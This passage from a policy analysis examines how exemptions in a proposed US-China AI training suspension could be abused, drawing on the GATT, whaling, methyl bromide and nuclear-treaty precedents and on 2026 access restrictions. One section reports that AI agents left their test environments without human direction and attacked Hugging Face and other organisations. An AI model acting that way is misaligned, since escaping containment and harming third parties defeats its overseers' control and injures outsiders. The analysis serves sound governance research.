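Several assumptions make these times short. Scher and colleagues describe 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation as "realistic but optimistic". Training at 16-bit precision would double every time estimate, as would 25 per cent utilisation. The calculation also assumes that fast links join all the chips, but the owner of a cluster meant only to run finished models might not have bought such links. It leaves out failed runs and the trial runs that developers use to choose a method, and it assumes that the operator has the staff and the data.

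On the other hand, chips newer than the H100 would finish sooner, and better algorithms would make each run more productive.

If runs took four times as long as estimated, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take five days instead of one, which is still too little time for most governments to notice and respond. A run of 10^26 would take about 15 months, and the other side would have a fair chance of learning about it. An exemption for a cluster of this size is therefore hard to reconcile with a ban at 10^24 FLOP unless the parties can check what the chips are doing, but easier to reconcile with a ban at 10^26.

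### If the exemption allows only inference

Suppose instead that each state may use the cluster to run its existing model but not to train. If the operators obey, the table no longer applies, and neither state has a new model at the end. This is a much smaller concession than allowing training, but the amount of computing still matters because it determines how many copies can run at once.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and producing one token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token and the chips run at a tenth of their maximum 8-bit speed, because inference usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does, the cluster would produce roughly 10 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, it could run 200,000 copies day and night. If the model used ten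 times as many weights per token, the cluster could run 20,000. Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, so the true number could lie outside this range, but sorting radar returns probably requires far fewer copies.

An operator could use the spare copies for AI research without changing the model's weights. The copies could look for more efficient training methods, research that the draft restricts for humans too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If exempt copies found another improvement of that size, a lawful training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what previously took 7.2 × 10^24. The discovery might fit into a few pages of text, and counting chips would not reveal it.

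The copies could also write training data. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 10 million tokens a second, the exempt cluster would write that much text in about 17 days. The owner could use the text to help train a different model at another site, or store it until the suspension ended. Under the draft, inspectors would see the data for any declared run above 10^22 FLOP, so the text would mainly help a party that had a hidden cluster or was waiting for the agreement to lapse.

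The exempt system's performance could also improve. Some recent models give better answers when they spend more computing on each question, which Scher and colleagues cite as an early sign that limits on training may become less effective. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that do not change the weights, such as better prompting. An operator could keep improving how it instructs and combines copies of the system without any training.

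How much research today's models can do is partly disputed, but the share was already large by mid-2026. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies. He proposed mandatory testing of frontier models for four kinds of risk, one of which was automated research that could speed up the other three. According to company figures reported by Goldstein, AI models were generating 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier.

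These figures come from a company that sells coding models, and they count code rather than discoveries. Engineers still had to choose what to build and judge the results. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but that "it may be capable of it in the near future" (quoted in Tech Trenches). Even with these limits, the figures are enough to show that a finished model is more than a product in use, because at a leading laboratory it also does a large part of the research staff's work.

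A good reply in defence of inference-only exemptions is that researchers test most ideas about training by training something, which the exemption forbids on the exempt chips. Anthropic reported that the length of tasks its models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, but that growth came largely from new models, whose development a suspension would stop. Any training ideas that models on exempt chips produced would have to be tested elsewhere. The draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, so small experiments would remain possible at many sites, while large ones would need a forbidden cluster. The danger of exempt inference therefore depends heavily on how well the ban on training holds everywhere else.

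Under a rule announced on 30 November, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend) is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research is exempt, and that no outsider can check. An agreement between states would face the same problem. Research on why a model misbehaves can also show how to make it perform better, so a laboratory with an exemption for safety research would have some freedom in how it labelled its work.

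### Who kept access to restricted models in 2026

Governments and companies restricted several frontier models in 2026, and these cases show who tends to keep a powerful model when others cannot have it. However, none was part of a mutual suspension, and most involved one American company.

The earliest case was Anthropic's decision in April not to put Mythos Preview on general sale because it was so good at finding software flaws. The public never had access, but about 40 organisations did at first. Anthropic named 12 of them, and one source told Axios that the NSA was among the rest. The NSA's British counterparts said they could use the model through the UK's AI Security Institute. Defense One reported that Anthropic later expanded the programme, called Project Glasswing, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and it then grew to about 200. An intelligence agency thus had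 access to a model that ordinary companies could not buy, without any formal exemption.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June offered the government a more regular form of early access. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to set a classified threshold within 60 days for deciding which models were "covered" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Developers could then let the government review a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require licences, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

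The order left access to existing models unchanged, but other users would get a new model up to a month after the government. If a suspension of releases began during that month, they would have to wait indefinitely. The government could then have a model that nobody else outside the developer had, and a rival might never learn which one. Drafters should ask what happens to models under review on the day a suspension starts.

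Three days later the administration issued a directive on AI in national security. It told the security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their personnel depend on, by contract or by other means, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. This is sensible for an agency worried about losing a tool in wartime, but it also means that a developer that had promised to halt its models might be unable to halt the government's copy.

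On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. The effects differed widely between users:

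| Users | What they lost | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5 | Anthropic's other public models |
| Organisations in Glasswing | Mythos 5 | For some, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, Mythos Preview |
| Parts of the NSA | Mythos 5 | Possibly earlier versions, under older arrangements |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The place in Glasswing it had been offered | Anthropic's other public models |
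| Anthropic's employees | Both models, if they were foreign nationals | The order did not bar US nationals |

The NSA's loss of access shows that security agencies do not always keep the best model. A broad, quickly written order cut off some of the government's own analysts and, as Just Security pointed out, allied governments that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Need had little to do with who kept access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* found that access followed the export rule, and that Anthropic appeared to decide case by case which existing users could keep the preview.

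When the Commerce Department reversed course, it first restored access to the version with fewer safeguards, and only for a small group. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed blocked, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and institutions would benefit. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, but foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

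Something similar happened to OpenAI without a formal ban. At the administration's request, it first gave its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners, so the government in effect chose who outside the company could use it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to split the model into restricted tiers.

Anthropic's pause of 30 November was again the company's own decision. It stopped the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Existing users kept access to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which had come out on 9 November, but the public will not get newer models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse.

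Anthropic kept the newer models for itself, subject to the 14-day wait. US agencies may also have access, because in June the company promised designated government partners early use of any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceX, had described this kind of restraint in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). A suspension between states that covered only releases would likewise leave developers, and possibly government agencies, with access to new models.

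## Choosing who approves an exemption

Someone has to ask an applicant the five questions and decide whether the answers are good enough. In the American cases of 2026, a single government or company usually made that decision for its own users. In a mutual suspension, the rival bears much of the risk of a bad decision, so it will want a say in it.

Existing laws and treaties handle exemptions in four ways. Some exclude a whole field, some let the state that invokes an exception judge its own case, some let a state issue permits that others review afterwards, and some require the parties to approve each exemption in advance. The evidence, mostly from trade, whaling and pesticides, shows how governments behave when they hold each of these powers, but a wrongly exempted pesticide does far less harm than a wrongly exempted frontier model might.

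### Leaving defence out: the European exclusions

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems that suppliers sell or agencies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army or a private contractor does the work. Nobody has to apply for the exclusion, give reasons or register the system. In practice, the agency or its supplier decides that the exclusion applies, and a regulator would have to find out about the system some other way.

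The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, clarifies that a company selling one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply. The Act also covers police use of a system borrowed from an army. But an intelligence agency can buy a civilian product and use it for national security without the Act applying. The Act can therefore cover one use of a model's weights and not another, depending on who is using them and why.

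Article 2(3) also refers only to AI systems, whereas the Act's research exemptions refer to both systems and models. The developer of a general-purpose model may therefore find it hard to argue that a defence contract exempts the model itself from the Act.

*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Verfassungsblog, 2024) argues that the AI Act's national-security exclusion probably conflicts with EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, but the Act extends it to private companies. The court's definition of national security also overlaps heavily with that of public security, which EU law does regulate. The court tries to separate the two by how serious the threat is and whether it is present or foreseeable, but a company placing a product on the market can't know which kind of threat its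 buyer will face.

Vogiatzoglou expects commercial interests to limit use of the exclusion somewhat, because a supplier that serves both police forces and intelligence agencies would have to build two versions. That restraint would be weaker under a suspension, because a supplier could have to give up the whole product to comply, rather than just do the paperwork and testing that the AI Act requires. A separate defence version would therefore be much more attractive.

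In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended other parts of Article 2 but left the defence and research exclusions unchanged.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, the convention excludes national defence altogether, and a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. SecurityWeek also quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who said the convention's broad wording and many caveats raise serious questions about whether anyone can enforce it.

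Vogiatzoglou points out that governments using these exclusions must still obey other treaties, including the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. But if a mutual AI suspension excluded defence, no other international rule would limit the size of the model a defence ministry could train.

It is hard to judge how well these exclusions have worked, because excluded systems generate no applications, refusals or reports to count.

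A weaker form of the same reservation appears in a declaration on military AI from a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending agreed to 20 principles. One was to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", a condition each government interprets for itself. The United States and China declined to sign the declaration even though it is not binding.

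Attendees mentioned strained relations between the United States and Europe as a reason some countries hesitated, so the wording may not have been the main obstacle. Still, drafters should not assume a generous security clause will be enough to bring in the two states that matter most to an AI suspension.

### The research exemption and the escaped agents

The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests "in real world conditions". In the summer of 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) got out of their tests, which exposed a gap between the exemption and its exception.

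OpenAI disclosed in July that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had intended to run contained tests, which the Act exempts, but the agents affected real systems.

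European officials have since given several accounts of where the exemption ends. In September the European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offered a simpler rule in October. The Commission would not apply the Act during testing, but the Act would apply once a model left the test and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

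On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within the month. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That reading would cover earlier stages of research than the October rule seems to. No court has yet decided which reading is right.

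The Act did not require the companies to tell anyone they were relying on the exemption, so outsiders knew little until something went wrong. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, said of the first escape that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", as The Next Web reported. In a suspension, the rival might learn of a failed exempt experiment the same way, or not at all. A drafter can avoid part of this problem by exempting research from the ban but not from the duty to declare and report. The text should also name the body that decides when an activity no longer counts as a test.

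### Judging one's own case: Article XXI of the GATT

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the 1947 treaty at the core of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XXI allows a member to break the trade rules by taking any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to the arms trade and military supplies, or the member must take it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The article also allows a member to withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests.

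For decades governments disagreed over how much of the clause the words "it considers" cover. If they cover all of it, a state only has to invoke the clause to be exempt. Sweden invoked it in 1975 to restrict shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Other members were sceptical, but no panel ruled on the restriction, and Sweden dropped most of it in 1977.

The first WTO ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security claim, and the United States, which took part as a third party, agreed. The panel rejected that argument and applied a test with three steps:

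1. The panel itself decides whether a listed situation exists. An emergency in international relations means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
2. The state chooses its essential security interests, but must do so in good faith and explain them well enough for others to see that they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
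3. The state judges what is necessary, provided that the measure has some plausible connection with the emergency.

The panel ruled for Russia, finding that Russia's relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014 and that the transit restrictions were not too remote from that emergency. In 2020 another panel applied much the same test to Saudi Arabia's dispute with Qatar and found that one measure failed the third step. Saudi Arabia had taken no criminal action against a pirate broadcaster showing a Qatari company's sports channels, and the panel saw no connection between that and the country's security.

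In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs at the World Trade Organization, whose panels ruled against the United States in December 2022. The panels found that the situation the United States described, mainly a worldwide surplus of steel and aluminium capacity, was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations.

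The US Trade Representative's office rejected the rulings, said the WTO had no authority to review a member's security decisions, and refused to remove the tariffs. In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The rulings therefore never became binding. In June 2025 President Trump raised both tariffs to 50 per cent.

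Drafters of an AI agreement could divide the work as the 2019 test does, with an outside body checking the facts that a clause lists and the state judging what its defence requires. But the listed facts would need to be much narrower than an "emergency in international relations". The United States and China could plausibly claim "heightened tension" in most years, so the outside body's check would exclude very little.

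The larger difficulty is that the United States has maintained, under presidents of both parties, that nobody else may review its security claims. It would probably do the same in negotiations on AI. An agreement that relied on such review could lose that safeguard in the first serious dispute. If the United States won't accept review in advance, a drafter should treat the clause as fully self-judging when estimating how the other side might use it.

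### Permits that a state issues to itself: scientific whaling

Under Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, a government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in numbers and on conditions it chooses. The International Whaling Commission, which administers the convention, receives proposed permits in advance so that its Scientific Committee can comment, but neither body can refuse a permit. The convention also requires governments to have the carcasses processed as far as practicable, so a research programme can lawfully sell the meat.

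The clause attracted little attention while commercial whaling was legal. The Commission then set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season, and Japan began a large research programme in the Antarctic two years later. Over 18 seasons its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales. A second programme, JARPA II, started in 2005 with a yearly target of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. By 2013 Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales, 18 fin whales and no humpbacks under this programme.

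Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in 2010. In March 2014 the court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. It accepted that Article VIII gives a government discretion over permits, but held that whether a hunt is "for purposes of" research cannot depend only on that government's view. The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated aims, without judging Japan's motives.

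JARPA II passed the first part and failed the second. Japan offered little evidence that it had studied whether it could use non-lethal methods. It had roughly doubled the minke target without a convincing explanation, and the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small for the programme's own purposes. When catches fell far short of the target, with only 103 minke whales taken in the 2012/13 season, the researchers neither changed the design nor explained how the work could still succeed. Japan cited only two peer-reviewed papers based on the programme's catch. The court ordered it to revoke the existing permits and issue no more under JARPA II.

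Japan complied, and its ships killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In late 2015, however, it started a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and it met that target in each of the next four seasons. It had also excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention, and in July 2019 it ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

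The court's method would work well for an exempt AI system. A reviewer can compare the computing a declared purpose needs with what the operator uses, without having to prove bad faith. If a state declared a cluster for air defence and ran 200,000 copies of a language model on it, the state would need to explain the mismatch.

But this review after the event took nearly four years, and Japanese ships killed about 790 more minke whales while the case was pending. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 10,000-chip cluster, an operator could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four months, and an equally slow judgment would not remove the resulting weights. A state that issues its own AI permits would therefore have to give notice early enough for others to object before the work starts.

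### Collective approval: methyl bromide

The closest precedent for a critical-use exemption in an AI suspension is the one for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests. Because methyl bromide damages the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to end production and imports by 2005, except for uses that the parties to the treaty agreed were critical.

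The parties set the criteria in 1997, eight years before the deadline. Under those criteria, quoted in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use is critical only if going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. The applicant's government must also show that it is trying to reduce emissions and to find and approve substitutes, and that existing stocks will not cover the need.

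American growers apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the US government decides which uses to nominate. A committee of technical experts from many countries examines each nomination and recommends an amount. All the parties then decide at their annual meeting, normally by consensus, and EPA issues a rule allowing production. The whole process takes up to three years.

The parties approved some very small amounts. UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2005), published by the UN Environment Programme, lists 59 kilograms for Belgian churches, monuments and ships' quarters in 2006 and 180 kilograms for Belgian chicory. The American requests were of another order. US consumption in 1991, the baseline year, was 25,528 tonnes, according to *Other Regulatory Information*, another EPA page. Applying EPA's percentages to that baseline gives these approximate tonnages:

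| Year | US request, share of baseline | Approved, share of baseline | Approved, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% | 9,400 |
| 2006 | 35% | 32% | 8,200 |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% | 6,600 |
| 2008 | 23% | 21% | 5,400 |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 4,300 |
| 2010 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 3,200 |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% | 2,100 |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 560 |

The first request caused a serious dispute. PANNA, a network that campaigns against pesticides, notes that American use had fallen to 30 per cent of the baseline by 2002. The United States was therefore asking to use more in the first year of the ban than it had used three years earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* reports that some parties and environmental groups resisted, while American agribusiness and the chemical companies argued that substitutes were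 more expensive, less effective or unavailable.

The parties failed to agree at their regular meeting in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary one the following March. They allowed the United States most of what it wanted but limited new production to 30 per cent of the baseline, so the rest had to come from stocks. Down To Earth (2004) reported that industrialised countries received exemptions for 2005 of more than 12,500 tonnes at that meeting and another 2,600 at a later one. The United States received about three fifths of the total.

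American environmentalists then argued in court that EPA had allowed more than the parties' decisions permitted. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *NRDC v. EPA* that such decisions were international commitments that American judges could not enforce as law. An AI agreement whose technical body sets the terms of each exemption could have the same weakness unless each party's domestic law makes those terms binding.

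The later record is much better. Two later UNEP decisions approved a total of about 44 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2022, shared between Australia, Argentina and Canada. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* reports that researchers have found workable alternatives for most of the uses that counted as critical after 2005.

The approval process's contribution to the decline is less clear. The table shows that the parties cut each annual American request by only 5 to 14 per cent. Most of the decline came from smaller requests, and better substitutes would have reduced requests under any system. But growers had to reapply each year and explain why they had not switched. From 2005, UNEP's *Decision XVII/9* also required the experts to report the amounts requested, agreed, and licensed or used for each category. These requirements probably encouraged growers to adopt the substitutes sooner.

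The protocol also excludes methyl bromide used for quarantine, such as fumigating timber before export, from the phase-out, so this use doesn't need the parties' approval. It has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year, while critical uses, which do need approval, have almost disappeared. Quarantine rules in importing countries often require the gas, so the lack of review cannot explain the whole difference. Still, this rough comparison is a good reason to prefer a reviewed exemption to a scope exclusion wherever a party will accept review.

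Two features would transfer badly to AI. The first is that applicants describe their needs to foreign experts. A tomato grower can do this without endangering the country, but a defence ministry cannot be as open about its air defences. The second is the three-year cycle, which would be far too slow for a halt that begins within months. Negotiators could agree the first exemptions with the treaty, list them in an annex, and use the regular procedure for renewals and new requests.

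### The carve-out clause in the 2025 draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on advance approval, but far fewer states take part. Article IV(4) lets the Technical Body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can permit a training run above the 10^24 FLOP limit, under the Body's oversight. It can also create a presumption that the Body will approve runs in the monitored range below that limit. Either the United States or China can veto any carve-out.

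The main criterion is whether the activity is safe. Unlike a methyl bromide user, an applicant does not have to show that stopping the activity would do serious harm or that it has no substitute. This makes sense for narrow medical or driving systems, but it would be a poor basis for approving a general-purpose model for defence, which is not on the list and which a Director-General could hardly call safe. Any defence exemption should be a separate clause that includes a test of need.

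The draft also treats silence inconsistently. A carve-out stands unless the United States or China objects. But a training run under the carve-out still needs the signatures of both countries' inspectors, and the presumption of approval applies only to the Technical Body. If the draft is read literally, an inspector who fails to sign can stop a run that both governments have accepted. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, and it is unclear whether a government could later veto a carve-out that a hospital already depends on.

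*Article IV*, published online to accompany Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a variant of the clause that requires a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council. A council of two would still need both members to agree, but on a council of three, two could outvote the third. The variant also lets a developer treat a declared run in the monitored band as approved if it hears nothing for 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes.

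### Deadlock and traded approvals

The veto lets each of the two rivals block a bad exemption for the other, but it also lets them block a good one. China could refuse an exemption for an American hospital system because the United States had refused one for a Chinese system, or to gain an advantage in an unrelated trade dispute. The WTO's appeal system stopped working because one member withheld its consent to appointments, although it had no particular objection to most of the cases waiting.

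The effect of a deadlock depends on the default. If the system must stop until both sides agree, the state with less to lose can demand concessions in return for its consent. If the system may continue, the applicant has a reason to prolong the argument. A reasonable compromise would let an existing service continue for a short fixed period while the parties decide, but allow no new training until they do.

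In an emergency, the Montreal Protocol lets a party use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide without prior approval, provided it first notifies the treaty's secretariat. Experts review the case afterwards. An AI agreement could give each party a similarly small allowance of computing to respond to a sudden cyberattack or epidemic.

The opposite danger is that governments trade approvals. Suppose two governments each rate the benefit of their own defence exemption at 3 and the harm from their rival's at 2. If they voted on each request separately, each would veto the other's. If they trade, each comes out 1 ahead, so both exemptions pass even if an honest review would reject both. These values are invented, but the result holds whenever each side wants its own exemption more than it fears the other's. Countries without a vote would bear part of the risk from both systems and have no way to object.

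The methyl bromide meetings gave some protection against this, because most of the governments present had no large request of their own to trade. The draft has only two voters, and both would probably want defence exemptions. The Executive Council can invite other parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote. Drafters could strengthen this provision by requiring a written technical opinion on each request before the vote, and written reasons from any government that vetoes or overrides it. Adding one or two voting members without frontier AI programmes would help more, but the United States and China may not agree to let anyone else decide on their defences.

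Civilian requests can follow a procedure close to the one for methyl bromide, since hospitals and grid operators can disclose what reviewers need. For defence, the two powers will probably accept at most a narrower review, in which each state judges its own military need but an outside body checks a short list of facts before the exemption begins.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the user must show | Who can refuse | How it has worked |
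|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion (EU AI Act, Council of Europe convention) | The agency or its supplier | Nothing in advance | Nobody in advance; regulators or courts might object later | Almost no public record; officials still disagree about where the Act's research exemption ends |
| Security exception (GATT Article XXI) | The state that invokes it | If challenged, a listed situation, good faith and a plausible connection | Nobody in advance; a WTO panel can reject the claim later | Russia won in 2019; the United States lost in 2022 and kept its tariffs |
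| Self-issued permit (scientific whaling) | The state whose nationals hold the permit | A research plan, open to comment | Nobody in advance; a court can rule against it later | Japan lost in 2014, ended that programme, started another and left the convention |
| Collective approval (methyl bromide) | All parties, after expert review | Serious disruption, no feasible substitute and efforts to find one | The applicant's own government, or the parties | Large early approvals, then a fall to about 44 tonnes for 2022 |
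| Carve-out in the 2025 draft (Article IV(4)) | The Technical Body | That the activity is safe | The Director-General, the United States or China | Untried |

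## Writing limits into an exemption

The terms of an approved exemption determine what else the holder can do with the same model and chips, and for how long. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar drafting problem in the 1970s, when they wanted to limit nuclear weapons tests while allowing nuclear explosions for civil engineering.

### The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The treaty did not cover civil explosions, which the Soviet Union was using to create reservoirs and put out gas-well fires. This was a serious gap. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House paper of May 1976, states that there was "no essential distinction" between the technology of civil and military devices. Either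 country could therefore have dug a canal with a 500-kiloton device and learned how a 500-kiloton warhead would perform.

Negotiators found no way to permit larger civil explosions without providing that military benefit, according to *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) therefore applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each individual civil explosion and left larger ones for later talks.

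Canal-building called for a different rule, because engineers would fire a row of charges almost together. Distant seismometers could not reliably separate the charges, so a party might have hidden an oversized explosion among smaller ones. The treaty defined a group as two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, with links of at most 40 kilometres between the charges. A group could total 1,500 kilotons if no single charge exceeded 150. Observers' rights increased with the opportunity to cheat:

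| Planned yield | Observers from the other side |
|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | None; the other side relied on its own distant monitoring and the data it received |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Present if both sides agreed they were needed |
| Group above 150 kilotons | Required, with the right to measure each explosion |
| Group of 500 to 1,500 kilotons | Required, and also free to set up local seismometers to detect an undeclared explosion |

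The party carrying out an explosion, however small, had to report its purpose, place, date, planned yield and geology beforehand and its results afterwards. An agreed statement specified that testing new explosive designs did not count as a peaceful application. Neither side could leave the treaty while the weapons-test treaty remained in force.

Nobody tried the observer rules on a real civil explosion, because the treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the last Soviet civil explosion in 1988 and the last American one in 1973. The treaty therefore shows what two rivals were willing to sign, but not whether observers would have detected cheating. Verification was also easier than it would be for AI, because seismometers in other countries can estimate the size of an explosion, while a training run produces no comparable signal.

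The treaty's main rule would still suit AI. An exempt training run should be subject to the same FLOP limit as any other, because the resulting weights are equally useful whatever the run was for. The carve-outs in the draft by Scher and colleagues depart from that rule because they can permit larger runs.

The group rule would suit repeated retraining. The draft limits each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP but does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count toward one limit. Twenty runs at half the limit would use ten times the permitted computing on one model. An exemption should therefore count all further training of a model and its copies as a single run.

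### Limits on the use, the model and its training

A closed list of uses stops the holder of an exemption from using it for unapproved work. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* permits the chemicals under its strictest controls only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts those purposes justify. A closed list also excludes honest users whose needs nobody foresaw, such as a hospital in a new epidemic.

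The list fails if its terms are too broad. "Research" covers almost anything a laboratory does, and a ministry might say that "cyber defence" includes breaking into an attacker's servers. The convention therefore adds limits on quantities and equipment. A list for AI should also prohibit specific uses, such as AI research or writing training data, much as the 1976 agreed statement ruled out weapons development.

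A general-purpose model could serve every use on the list and many others, so the exemption should also name the model and freeze its weights. The parties can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They can then check the fingerprint to detect whether a holder has substituted a stronger model under the same name.

Frozen models degrade as the world changes. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In the first, the inputs look different but mean the same thing, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In the second, the right answer for a given input changes, as when attackers begin to use a harmless-looking program for break-ins. Repairing a model after the second kind of change is expensive and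 typically requires newly labelled examples.

A frozen model can still become more capable by using more computing on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says that software that gives the model tools and a lasting memory can also make it more capable. The paper suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 FLOP in a model that uses enough computing on each answer.

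A drafter could freeze the surrounding software too, but that would make ordinary repairs difficult. Ansari also rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that is itself running the model. Limits on the software surrounding a model in a defence cluster would depend largely on trusting the operator to comply.

A ban on training blocks the most direct way to gain a new capability, but it also stops an honest operator from correcting a model's errors. Drafters may therefore be tempted to permit updates below some threshold. The European Commission's guidelines use a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute to help decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that threshold would be more than 300 times the draft's limit on post-training.

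Any computing threshold also misses some methods. Afdideh and colleagues point to techniques that can change a model's behaviour substantially with very little computing, such as editing particular facts in its weights or adjusting its internal signals while it runs. The ban should therefore cover every change to the weights, by any method, and specify separately whether the operator may adjust the signals. It should also cover copies of the model, because the operator could otherwise train a copy at another site.

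### Limits on chips and staff

A cap on chips reduces the spare capacity an operator could divert to forbidden work. Under the earlier assumptions for the 10,000-chip cluster, about 32 H100s running all year could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and about three could reach the post-training limit. A cap alone therefore gives strong protection only when the system is very small. It also leaves honest operators little spare capacity for a sudden attack or a rush of patients, and it becomes less effective as better software gets more work from each chip.

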